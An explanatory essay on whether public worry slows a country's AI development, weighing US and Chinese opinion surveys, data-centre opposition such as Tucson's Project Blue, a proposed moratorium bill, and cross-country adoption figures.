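# Does public opinion slow a country's AI development?

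## What does it mean for public opinion to slow a technology?

Public opinion is what a population says in surveys or shows by voting. Many people assume that a worried public slows a country's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and an enthusiastic one speeds it up. This assumption comes up most often in talk of a race between the United States and China, because people in China tell pollsters that they are far more hopeful about AI than Americans are. People made similar arguments about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and embryonic stem cell research. Some countries went ahead with these technologies while others held back, and publics differed over them too. But countries can differ in both opinion and policy without one causing the other, and "slow" can mean several things.

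### A fear and a hope

In *The U.S. May Lose the AI Race Because of An Unchecked Techno-Panic*, from about 2019, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that Americans' lack of enthusiasm for AI could undercut support for the policies that keep the United States ahead. He thought public anxiety was already behind calls to limit and delay AI. He expected the fear to fade as people got used to the technology, but worried that China might catch up in the meantime.

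David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made much the same argument at Davos in January 2026 (Bove, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, 2026). He contrasted low optimism in Western countries with high optimism in China and tied it to state legislation. With 1,200 different state laws clamping down on innovation, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race".

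People who want more regulation than Sacks have the same fear. Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, warned that a backlash could derail the country's AI ambitions, and recommended safety rules and help for displaced workers. Nur Laiq, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued in the Financial Times that the United States will fall behind China if Americans feel that others have forced AI on them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried a translation of the article, *美国AI为何可能输给中国？* (2026), or "Why might American AI lose to China?" These writers agree that opinion matters but differ on what to do about it. Laiq proposes a year-long national dialogue, while Castro recommended educating the public about AI's benefits.

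Others hope that the assumption is true. Some researchers think that advanced AI could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, and that public worry might slow its development. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, wrote that if people broadly condemned AI progress, this would influence job choices, the policies of AI labs and national laws. She listed valuable technologies that she thought caution had slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning.

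A later forum post, *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, describes three mechanisms. Hostile opinion makes it easier for people with leverage, such as whistleblowers and journalists, to use it. It pushes companies into public promises that activists, investors and regulators can later hold them to. It also creates political obstacles, because a city council member or state attorney general can easily win support by opposing AI. The post's central claim is that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, and it cites the failed repeal of Obamacare and the abandoned Keystone XL pipeline. Both depended on a single, visible government decision. Training an AI model is mostly a private decision, so the examples apply better to a data centre that needs a permit than to work inside a lab.

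Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, doubted that public feeling would move policymakers. In a comment on Grace's essay, he agreed that there was some public support for restraint, but thought it weaker than concern about climate change and nuclear war, which had not ended fossil fuel production or nuclear arsenals. He thought officials and scientists would put economic growth and national security first if they regarded a public fear as confused and politically weak. Another commenter replied that genetically modified crops had met weaker opposition than fossil fuels and had slowed down anyway. Economies already ran on fossil fuels, whereas governments could restrict a new crop without much immediate economic harm. If that reply is right, opposition may more easily slow a model that nobody has trained yet than a chatbot in daily use, because the economy doesn't yet rely on the untrained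 model.

### What could slow down

"AI progress" covers at least four activities. Research is the search for new methods, in universities as well as companies. Frontier development is the research and training that produce the most capable AI models, and only a few companies do it. Data-centre building supplies the computing power that companies use to train models and run them for customers. Adoption is the use of AI by people, firms and governments.

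Writers on both sides switch between these, mostly without saying so. One of Castro's survey questions asked whether self-driving cars would make roads safer. Doubts about that might slow the cars' adoption, but his conclusion was about which country leads in AI. The forum post likewise groups bans on facial recognition in San Francisco and Boston (adoption) with resistance to data centres in Northern Virginia (building) and whistleblowing at AI labs (frontier development).

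The activities do affect one another. Customers' payments help finance the next model, and the next model needs data centres, so a delay in one activity can delay the others. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that relies on this link. It would impose a national moratorium on AI data centres until Congress had put safeguards in place. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) gives slower AI development as the purpose. An opinion piece in The Washington Times also interpreted the bill as an attempt to slow AI, and objected that progress would have to wait for political approval. Whether a halt to building would slow frontier development depends on how short of computing power developers are, and on whether they would cut back first on training or on serving customers.

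### Whose opinion

A majority in a survey, an organised group and a country's elite can each want a technology to slow down, but they have very different means of slowing it. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Most of them will never attend a zoning hearing, and the few dozen people who do may have more effect on a particular data centre than the millions who agree with them but don't attend.

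Sacks has argued that the organised groups created the mass opinion, writing in November 2025 that public distrust of AI is not organic. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of his theory, the distrust was manufactured by a $1 billion network of donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and time. If so, a law that followed the distrust would be the donors' achievement. Campaigns probably do shape what people worry about. But when Lissner met more than 300 Americans in late 2025 to ask them about foreign policy, they wanted to talk about AI, including their electricity bills and the hum of nearby data centres, which people can notice without a campaign.

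Elite opinion means the views of officials, executives and leading scientists, which can differ widely from the public's. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks the field, found that 73% of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. Elites also disagree with each other. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, called on the United States and China to pace AI development, while Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seemed uninterested. If American developers did slow down, it would be hard to tell whether public opinion was the cause, because some of the people running the labs wanted a slowdown too.

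### From worry to delay

Several things usually have to happen before mass opinion delays a technology, and the process can fail at any step. People have to worry about the technology enough to change how they vote or spend. Somebody has to organise them and find a place where the work can be stopped or held up. The people in charge there then have to decide in the organisers' favour, and the decision has to delay the work significantly.

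Public concern about a technology may not slow it, because people who are concerned do not always want less of it. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about half of Americans also rated promoting technological innovation as highly important for the government. Some people who worry about AI may want it supervised but not delayed.

The next link is salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others, for instance when they vote. A politician can safely ignore a view that most voters hold but almost none vote on. The forum post treats salience as the bottleneck, since fewer than 0.5% of Americans named anything like AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire found AI still missing from Gallup's list in 2026, but he expected it to be the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election as disruption began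 to affect people personally. By October 2026 data centres were prominent in major political races, so salience can rise quickly, and for one activity (building) before the others.

Even when a worry is salient, someone has to organise people to act on it, whether by calling a meeting, hiring a lawyer or running for office. Political parties often do this, but few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, and a voter who wants slower development may have no obvious candidate.

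Organisers then need a way to slow the technology. One way is through a veto point, a place in a decision process, such as a zoning board, a court or a blocking minority, where one actor can stop or hold up a project. Data centres pass several veto points before construction, but a training run passes hardly any once a company has the chips and the power. Where no veto point exists, opponents may still have a market channel, in which customers, suppliers, employees or investors refuse to deal with a company. In July 2026 a recycling business in Tucson, Arizona, stopped selling water to the builders of a data centre called Project Blue after a public backlash, as Cree reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (2026).

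Public opinion slows a technology only if whoever holds the veto uses it. The moratorium bill reached Congress, but WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) rated it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sacks refers to 1,200 state laws, but McGuire counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, and a bill doesn't delay anything until a legislature passes it.

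Finally, a decision against a project may not delay it. Suppose a utility cannot connect a new site to the grid before 2029. A moratorium that leaves the developer enough time to build before then does not change the opening date.

Opposition can also have an effect without going through every step in the chain. The forum post points out that companies that expect punishment may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations, before any official acts. Because this response leaves no vote or court order as evidence, it is easy to miss or exaggerate.

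### Compared with what?

Public opinion slows a technology when opposition makes a given level of capability or capacity arrive later than it otherwise would have. The delay is the number of months between the actual date and the date it would have arrived without opposition. Nobody can observe that second date, so researchers have to estimate it from similar places where opposition was weaker, from plans that predate the protests, or from the progress of projects that faced the same costs but no opponents. A cancelled project is poor evidence of delay by itself, because companies also cancel projects that nobody opposed.

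One possibility is reverse causation, in which policy or experience shapes opinion. A country where many people already use AI at work may become optimistic about it because of that use. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar link. People who called themselves more familiar with AI applications were more likely to think American leadership vital, even after the researchers controlled for sex, education and age. A single survey cannot show whether familiarity produced the attitude or enthusiasts sought out the tools. Castro clearly believed that familiarity shapes attitudes, because he recommended more government use of AI to reduce public fear.

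Public opposition and delay can also have the same cause. An accident at a nuclear reactor frightens the public and leads regulators to demand costlier designs, so building would slow even if nobody protested. Electricity prices could be such a cause for AI. Lissner describes rising bills as a main source of anger at data centres, and expensive power also gives developers a reason to build less.

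Finally, blocked work may relocate, which makes the local loss larger than the total loss. Suppose a county turns away a 500-megawatt data centre and the developer builds 400 megawatts in the next state six months later. The county has lost 500 megawatts, but the country has lost only 100, plus six months' use of the other 400. If the work goes abroad, someone who worries about the American lead counts the whole project as lost, while someone who wants AI to slow down everywhere has gained very little. The moratorium bill would try to prevent such moves by banning exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

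Even for a single site, such as the Project Blue data centre, it is hard to measure how much public opinion slowed development. In August 2025 Tucson's city council, under heavy public pressure, voted unanimously against annexing the land, which would have given the data centre access to city water. AZ Luminaria (2025), a local news outlet, immediately reported that the vote did not end the project in the region. The surrounding county had already approved rezoning and a sale of 290 acres, so the developer, Beale Infrastructure, went ahead outside the city with a cooling system that did not need the city's water. By December the state's utility regulator had approved the power supply by four votes to one, and Beale planned to start operating in 2027, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

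A year later, the target was to finish in 2028 (Kunichoff, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, 2026). Starting operations and finishing construction are different milestones, so the two dates do not establish a one-year delay. It is also unclear how much of any delay the council's vote caused. The planned cooling changed after the vote, and Amazon's cloud division, the planned operator, then withdrew. Public opposition did not stop the project, but it may have led Amazon to leave.

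## How much do countries differ in what they think of AI?

Public opinion can explain why AI develops more slowly in one country than in another only if the two publics think differently about AI. The best-known figures come from Ipsos polling in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). In 2025, about 84% of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services made them excited, compared with 38% in the United States. An opinion gap is the difference between two countries in the share of people who are favourable to, or worried about, a technology, and here it is 46 points. Surveys with other questions find smaller gaps, and some of the largest surveys leave out China.

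### International surveys

Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Across all the countries, 52% agreed with the statement "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and 59% agreed that such products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

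Expectations about daily life and work followed a similar pattern. In China, 78% thought AI would help them get things done faster, against 56% worldwide. Only 33% of Americans thought it would make their own job better, and 67% expected it to eliminate jobs rather than create them. In India, Mexico and South Korea, more than 60% expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

The Chinese figures need more caution than the rest because, although Ipsos supplied them to Stanford HAI, they may not appear in Ipsos's own published reports. Stanford HAI also lists levels of trust in government to regulate AI responsibly for 30 countries, but China is not one of them. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31%, and highest in Singapore, at 81%.

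Gaps in opinion between countries can change within a few years. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, Ipsos judged that attitudes had moved little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. People in Asia and Latin America were still more positive on average, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

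Public First, a London consultancy, found the same regional pattern when it polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that the balance of positive over negative feeling about AI in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. Among British people aged 18 to 24, net positivity fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though far more of them are still positive than negative. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes that Public First did not poll in China. Its results support a gap between the West and much of Asia, but cannot confirm the one between the United States and China.

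The World Values Survey, which academics run in many countries using the same questionnaire, asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including the United States but not China. Interviewing began in 2024 in 16 countries and in 2025 in the other eight. Among people who gave a view, 57% thought AI was good. Only 47% of the whole sample thought so, because 12% had not heard of AI and others did not know or did not answer.

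Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups by their populations' values and social circumstances, without using the answers about AI. Among people with a view, 66% were favourable towards AI in four religious and traditional countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), compared with 61% in ten more secular countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, and 57% in the other ten, which include Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. These differences are much smaller than those in the Ipsos data, though averaging over a group hides some variation between countries.

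Even which group is more favourable to AI depends on how one counts people who have never heard of it, who were more common in the religious countries. If they count as not favourable, the favourable share falls to roughly 54% in the religious countries and 57% in the secular ones, making the secular countries the more favourable group.

The best predictor of a favourable answer was a belief that science and technology make the world better, which ranked among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. A country's opinion of AI may therefore partly reflect an older attitude to technology in general. But people with similar values still disagreed about AI. When Flanders and Nungsari divided respondents into 11 types by their values and social position, the favourable share ranged only from 49% to 62% across types, and a person's type explained less than 1% of the variation in answers.

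### What Americans want

Americans had already become more worried about AI before the polls of 2026. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. On 24–28 September 2026, AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. Most supporters of both parties thought it too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

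Democrats and Republicans also agreed on much of what the government should do. About eight in ten adults wanted it to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, with similar answers from both parties. The parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. In a separate 2025 survey of all 50 states, which Stanford HAI summarises, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. The first view was more common than the second in every state, but more than a third of respondents were unsure.

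Many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In the survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

Some people must hold both views. In the two polls, 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast and 77% think American leadership is at least somewhat important. If the polls describe the same population, at least 41% think both (64 + 77 − 100). That minimum falls to 7% if only "extremely" or "very" important counts, though the true overlap is probably larger. Among Republicans, 54% thought AI was developing too fast and 54% thought leadership was extremely or very important.

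These views are compatible. Someone might want every country to slow down while the United States stays ahead, or might dislike the pace but prefer it to coming second. More Americans also thought China was more advanced in AI (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). A politician who knows only that most voters think AI is moving too fast does not know whether they would accept a slower pace if it meant falling behind China.

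### Safety or innovation?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what trade-offs people would make when regulating AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked the better one in each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

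Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology, because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development.

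Chinese respondents' estimated preference still leaned towards safety over innovation. They also agreed that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 in the United States and 4.8 in India. They preferred government rules to company rules, and national rules to international ones.

People's answers depend heavily on how the choice is worded. In a 21-country survey that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google, people preferred advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI to protecting affected industries through regulation, by 58% to 41%. This seems to contradict Lundgren and Tallberg, but protecting industries is a much less attractive reason for regulation than protecting people from harm. India was one of the few countries in the Google survey where more people chose regulation, yet it had one of the weakest preferences for safety in Lundgren and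 Tallberg's experiment.

### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the difference between countries may come from who answers the surveys. Online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people. In the World Values Survey data, people with a university education tended to view AI more favourably, so these samples probably exaggerate enthusiasm in countries such as India and China. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, and differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, according to Stanford HAI. This is fairly good evidence that sampling doesn't fully explain the gaps, although these controls don't remove the effect of living in a city or of being the sort of person who joins a survey panel.

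People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, including proposals with opposite aims. The researchers attributed this to a style of answering, and preferred the forced choices because nobody can agree with both options. A similar habit could inflate the Ipsos figure for excitement, but it would also inflate nervousness, and fewer than half of Chinese respondents said they were nervous. A habit of agreeing could account for some of the 46 points, but it can't easily explain why excitement in China was more than 34 points higher than nervousness.

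Careless answers could also distort the results, because people who choose at random appear to have weaker preferences than they do. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question that told respondents which answers to select. In India 53% failed it, compared with 44% in the United States and 31% in China. Since Chinese respondents were more attentive than American ones, inattention cannot explain why they favoured safety less strongly. The results changed little when the researchers dropped everyone who had failed.

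Self-censorship is harder to assess. Some Chinese respondents may avoid criticising a technology that their government promotes. Their strong support for regulation is weak evidence that they answered freely, because the Chinese state regulates AI too, so supporting regulation carries little risk. A list experiment would be a better test. Researchers would give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as that AI makes them nervous. Each person would report only how many statements they agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages would estimate the share of people who are nervous without revealing any individual's answer. Until someone runs such a test in China, how much self-censorship contributes to the gap will remain unknown.

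A country can also score high on both excitement and worry. Ipsos found in 2026 that almost as many people worldwide were nervous about AI as were excited, and that they were often the same people. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by 2. In a January 2023 survey of Americans that Dreksler and colleagues cite, the most common answer, from 46%, was that AI would do equal amounts of harm and good. Treating a difference in excitement between two countries as a difference in opposition to AI therefore overstates how far apart they are.

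Similar questions can give quite different results even within one country. In the spring of 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew that they trusted it to regulate AI effectively. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a similar contrast between AP-NORC's 64% and another poll that month, in which the figure was only half of registered voters. Since polls of the same country can differ by 13 or 14 points, gaps of that size between countries are weak evidence that their publics disagree.

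The gap between China and the United States is probably too large for question wording and sampling to explain, and it runs in the same direction in the Ipsos and Melbourne surveys and in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. But the 46-point figure comes from one question about excitement, so it does not measure the whole difference in what the two publics want.

### Salience

None of these questions measures how important people consider AI compared with other issues. Public First asked about this, and just over a third of its respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, according to GZERO Media (2026).

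American polls about present concerns give a very different impression. In the September 2026 poll that Gold reported, AI ranked last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. An organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had tried to defeat, commissioned the poll. It had little reason to want AI ranked last, which makes the result more believable. The result also fits the Gallup surveys, in which hardly anyone named AI as the country's most important problem.

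The methods explain much of the contrast. Gallup's respondents have to think of AI themselves and choose it over every other problem. Public First's respondents could include it among several concerns and were asked to look five years ahead. Many people may expect AI to become a serious problem but still vote based on the cost of living today. The American questions about current issues are therefore the better guide to what politicians will do before the next election.

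It is unclear whether AI came to matter more to Americans as an issue in the autumn of 2026. The poll in which AI ranked last dates from September, and no later poll has used the same list of issues. AP-NORC's poll later that month showed widespread worry about the pace of AI, but worry was already widespread when AI ranked last. There is no comparable ranking for China, so even if Chinese people are much less worried about AI than Americans are, that doesn't mean the issue matters less to them.

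## Do countries with more worried publics build or use less AI?

If public worry slows AI, countries with more worried publics should build or use less of it, other things being equal, but a simple comparison doesn't show this. The United States has one of the more worried publics and releases more leading models than any other country, while some of the most enthusiastic countries release few or none. More worried countries don't clearly use AI less either. But the comparison covers few countries, and they also differ in wealth and size.

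### Ten countries

The United States released 50 "notable", or high-impact, AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea five, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Data Party THU's summary, *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, adds one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom and lists no other countries.

The investment figures for the United States and China are not comparable with those for Europe. The Next Web (2026) gives private spending in the United States and China in 2025, while Stanford HAI gives the value of public AI contracts in three European countries from 2013 to 2024.

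The adoption figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft starts from anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for population, internet access and the devices people use in each country. The data on attitudes come from Ipsos surveys in 2025. The European entries describe the region's general pattern.

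| Country | Attitude to AI | Notable models, 2025 | AI investment | People aged 15–64 using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | More excited than nervous | None listed | – | 63.4% |
| France | Less excited, more nervous | 1 | $320m public | 47.8% |
| United Kingdom | Less excited, more nervous | 1 | $1.6bn public | 42.2% |
| South Korea | Over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys | 5 | – | 37.1% |
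| United States | 38% excited | 50 | $285.9bn private | 31.3% |
| Germany | Less excited, more nervous | None listed | $505m public | 31.1% |
| Japan | Low agreement with most statements about AI | None listed | – | 22.5% |
| India | Over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys | None listed | – | 17.6% |
| China | 84% excited | 30 | $12.4bn private | 16.4% |
| Indonesia | Among the most excited | None listed | – | 14.1% |

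The United States and China released 80 of the 88 notable models, although their publics have very different views of AI. Both have huge economies and large technology companies. Indonesia's public is enthusiastic about AI, but the country has much less money. Singapore is rich but has only about six million people. We can therefore learn very little about the effect of opinion from Indonesia's and Singapore's lack of notable models.

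The American lead doesn't rule out that worry slows AI development, because the United States might have led by more if its people had been less worried. An effect could also take years to appear, since most of the companies and research groups behind the models of 2025 existed before American concern rose sharply in 2023. And California alone received $218 billion of the American investment, so the views of a few thousand investors, executives and researchers may matter more than the national opinion that surveys measure.

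Even with better data, ten countries would be too few. A correlation across ten countries has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, or about 0.71 if the analysis also controls for wealth and population. Only a very strong relationship would meet that threshold, so failing to find one would not rule out a moderate effect.

### Rich countries use more and worry more

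Public opinion should affect adoption sooner than frontier development, because people who dislike AI can avoid using it without a vote or a lawsuit. Yet in the table, use averages 38% in the four Western countries and 31% in the three enthusiastic ones (Singapore, China and Indonesia). Without Singapore, the enthusiastic countries' average falls to 15%.

Wealth probably explains much of this. Stanford HAI finds that adoption rises strongly with a country's income per person. But *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites United Nations Development Programme polling in which trust in AI was highest in low-income countries and lowest in the richest ones. Differences in wealth could therefore hide a real effect of opinion. For example, if an optimistic public added five percentage points to a country's adoption and being rich added 25, rich, worried countries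 would still use AI more than poor, optimistic ones.

Comparing only rich countries partly avoids this problem, and the assumption fits these countries better. The two countries with the highest use, the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore, are both rich and optimistic. But use is almost 17 percentage points higher in France than in Germany, although both are rich and in the more nervous part of the world. Something other than general enthusiasm must account for most of that difference.

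Microsoft's earlier report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), attributes the leading countries' high adoption to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and had used the technology in public services for years before ChatGPT appeared. About 67% of people there trust AI, compared with 32% of Americans, and Microsoft thinks good experience of AI in daily life produced that trust. Microsoft sells AI to governments, so it has a reason to favour this explanation. If the explanation is right, the trust is partly a result of adoption.

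### Changes within a country

Following one country over a year or two removes some of the confusion caused by differences in wealth, because a country's wealth changes little in that time. In the United States, AI use rose from 26.3% in the first half of 2025 to 31.3% in early 2026. It reached 33.0% in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next set of figures. Over roughly the same period, Americans became less positive about AI. Growing worry did not stop adoption from rising, though it may have slowed it.

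AI use did not grow consistently faster in optimistic countries. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, users per head grew by 24% in India, 21% in Indonesia and 19% in the United States, but by only 8% in Singapore and 6% in China. Singapore already had so many users that fast growth was harder.

South Korea had the largest increase in AI use of the ten countries, from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft says Korean enthusiasm for AI was already strong, but the models were poor at Korean. On a benchmark based on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. New government policies and a craze for AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company, also brought in users. In Japan, where people are less enthusiastic about AI, use rose from 16.7% to 24.7% over the same year as models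 became better at Japanese. Enthusiasm may help, but neither country seems to have needed a change in opinion for AI use to rise.

Individuals also use technologies they distrust. Most people in Germany use AI but do not trust it, according to a German press release from Ipsos (2026). This may be because the tools are useful anyway, or because an employer or a search engine has presented them with AI. In Ipsos's international survey, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time in the past year. The share was 70% among people with higher incomes and 54% in low-income households, so income matters within countries as well as between them.

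Gallup found a similar mixture across 37 countries, with optimism outweighing concern overall and use varying widely (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). To learn whether worry reduces use, researchers would have to record people's attitudes and then track their AI use, ideally comparing people with similar jobs and incomes.

### Does China use more AI than the United States?

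By Microsoft's figures, Americans are almost twice as likely as Chinese people to use AI, but other surveys give different results. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares three of them and concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in adoption.

In July 2024, the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes found that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, though American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost no difference, with 56% using AI in Greater China and 57% in North America. Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age people in the United States used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 15.4% in China.

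Some of these surveys count organisations and others count people. An organisation counts as a user if one department has a chatbot, even if most of its employees never use it, so China can lead among organisations but trail among people. The ranking also depends on how a survey defines use. In the SAS results, China led on using AI at all, but not on fully implementing it. CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. The number of users may matter more for revenue or data than the share of people who use AI.

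The University of Melbourne's survey results differ even more from Microsoft's. More than 80% of employees in China and India said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. If only 17.6% of working-age Indians use AI at all, as Microsoft estimates, 80% of Indian employees can't be using it regularly. The survey's online sample probably missed many people in farming and informal work.

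But Microsoft's data probably miss some Chinese users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the measure leaves out AI features inside other software. The Chinese figure rose by only 0.1 points in early 2026, while use rose by at least 1.4 points in each of the other nine countries. A gap in the data seems a more likely explanation than a sudden halt in growth, given how enthusiastic the Chinese public is about AI.

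AI use also includes more than generative AI. China had about 2.03 million factory robots in operation in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States. Not all robots use AI, and China has far more factories to put them in, but a country could still be ahead in automation even if it uses chatbots less. The evidence is too inconsistent to say whether the more enthusiastic of these two countries uses more AI or less.

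### How use feeds back into development

Low adoption could eventually slow frontier development by reducing revenue. Weak demand may also make investors less willing to cover the shortfall. According to CSIS, continued American leadership depends on both growing adoption and healthy capital markets.

When people use AI, their questions and corrections also show developers where a model fails, and developers can train on some of them. China's 1.1 billion internet users give its companies a potential data advantage, although much of the world's online text is in English, which helps American developers.

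Companies learn by using a technology. Klaassen and McDonald argue that American manufacturers lost this benefit when they moved production abroad, because designers no longer saw what happened in the factory. A hospital or factory that uses AI every day may similarly discover faults and new uses that a laboratory would miss.

All three effects cross borders, which weakens the link between a country's public opinion and its own developers. South Korea has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, so Korean enthusiasm helps finance an American company. Meanwhile, the American company Airbnb uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service, according to CSIS. A worried public at home hurts a developer less if the developer can sell to enthusiastic customers abroad.

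Some users also matter much more to AI development than others. Programmers, including those at AI companies, can use AI to build better AI, and they have adopted it quickly. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the monthly number of code changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft. If many shoppers and office workers avoided AI, developers would lose revenue but could still use AI in their own research.

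### Invention or spread?

Adoption may matter to a country even if it has no effect on the frontier. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on how widely a country spreads general-purpose technologies than on who invents them. These technologies, such as electricity, can raise productivity in many industries. By his account, the United States rose in the late nineteenth century by spreading machine tools and mechanised production across its economy, even though Germany led in the science-based chemical industry. Spreading a technology this widely takes many people with ordinary engineering skills, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

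Applied to AI, the argument implies that a country with slightly worse models could gain more than its rival by using them in far more places. Klaassen and McDonald draw this conclusion. They also think that workers and customers who distrust AI will resist it, so the West can't spread AI widely without earning public trust. In the survey they cite, 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. On this view, a worried public could weaken a country by slowing its use of AI, even if it didn't delay the development of new models.

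Their evidence for the role of trust is thin. Many of their Chinese examples, such as automated ports and AI management of the power grid, depended on decisions by the state or large companies, and ordinary people had little chance to accept or refuse them. They also point out that Western firms mostly use AI in office work, which is harder to automate than factory work. That would slow adoption even if everyone trusted AI. France also has high personal use of AI, even though its region is among the more nervous about it.

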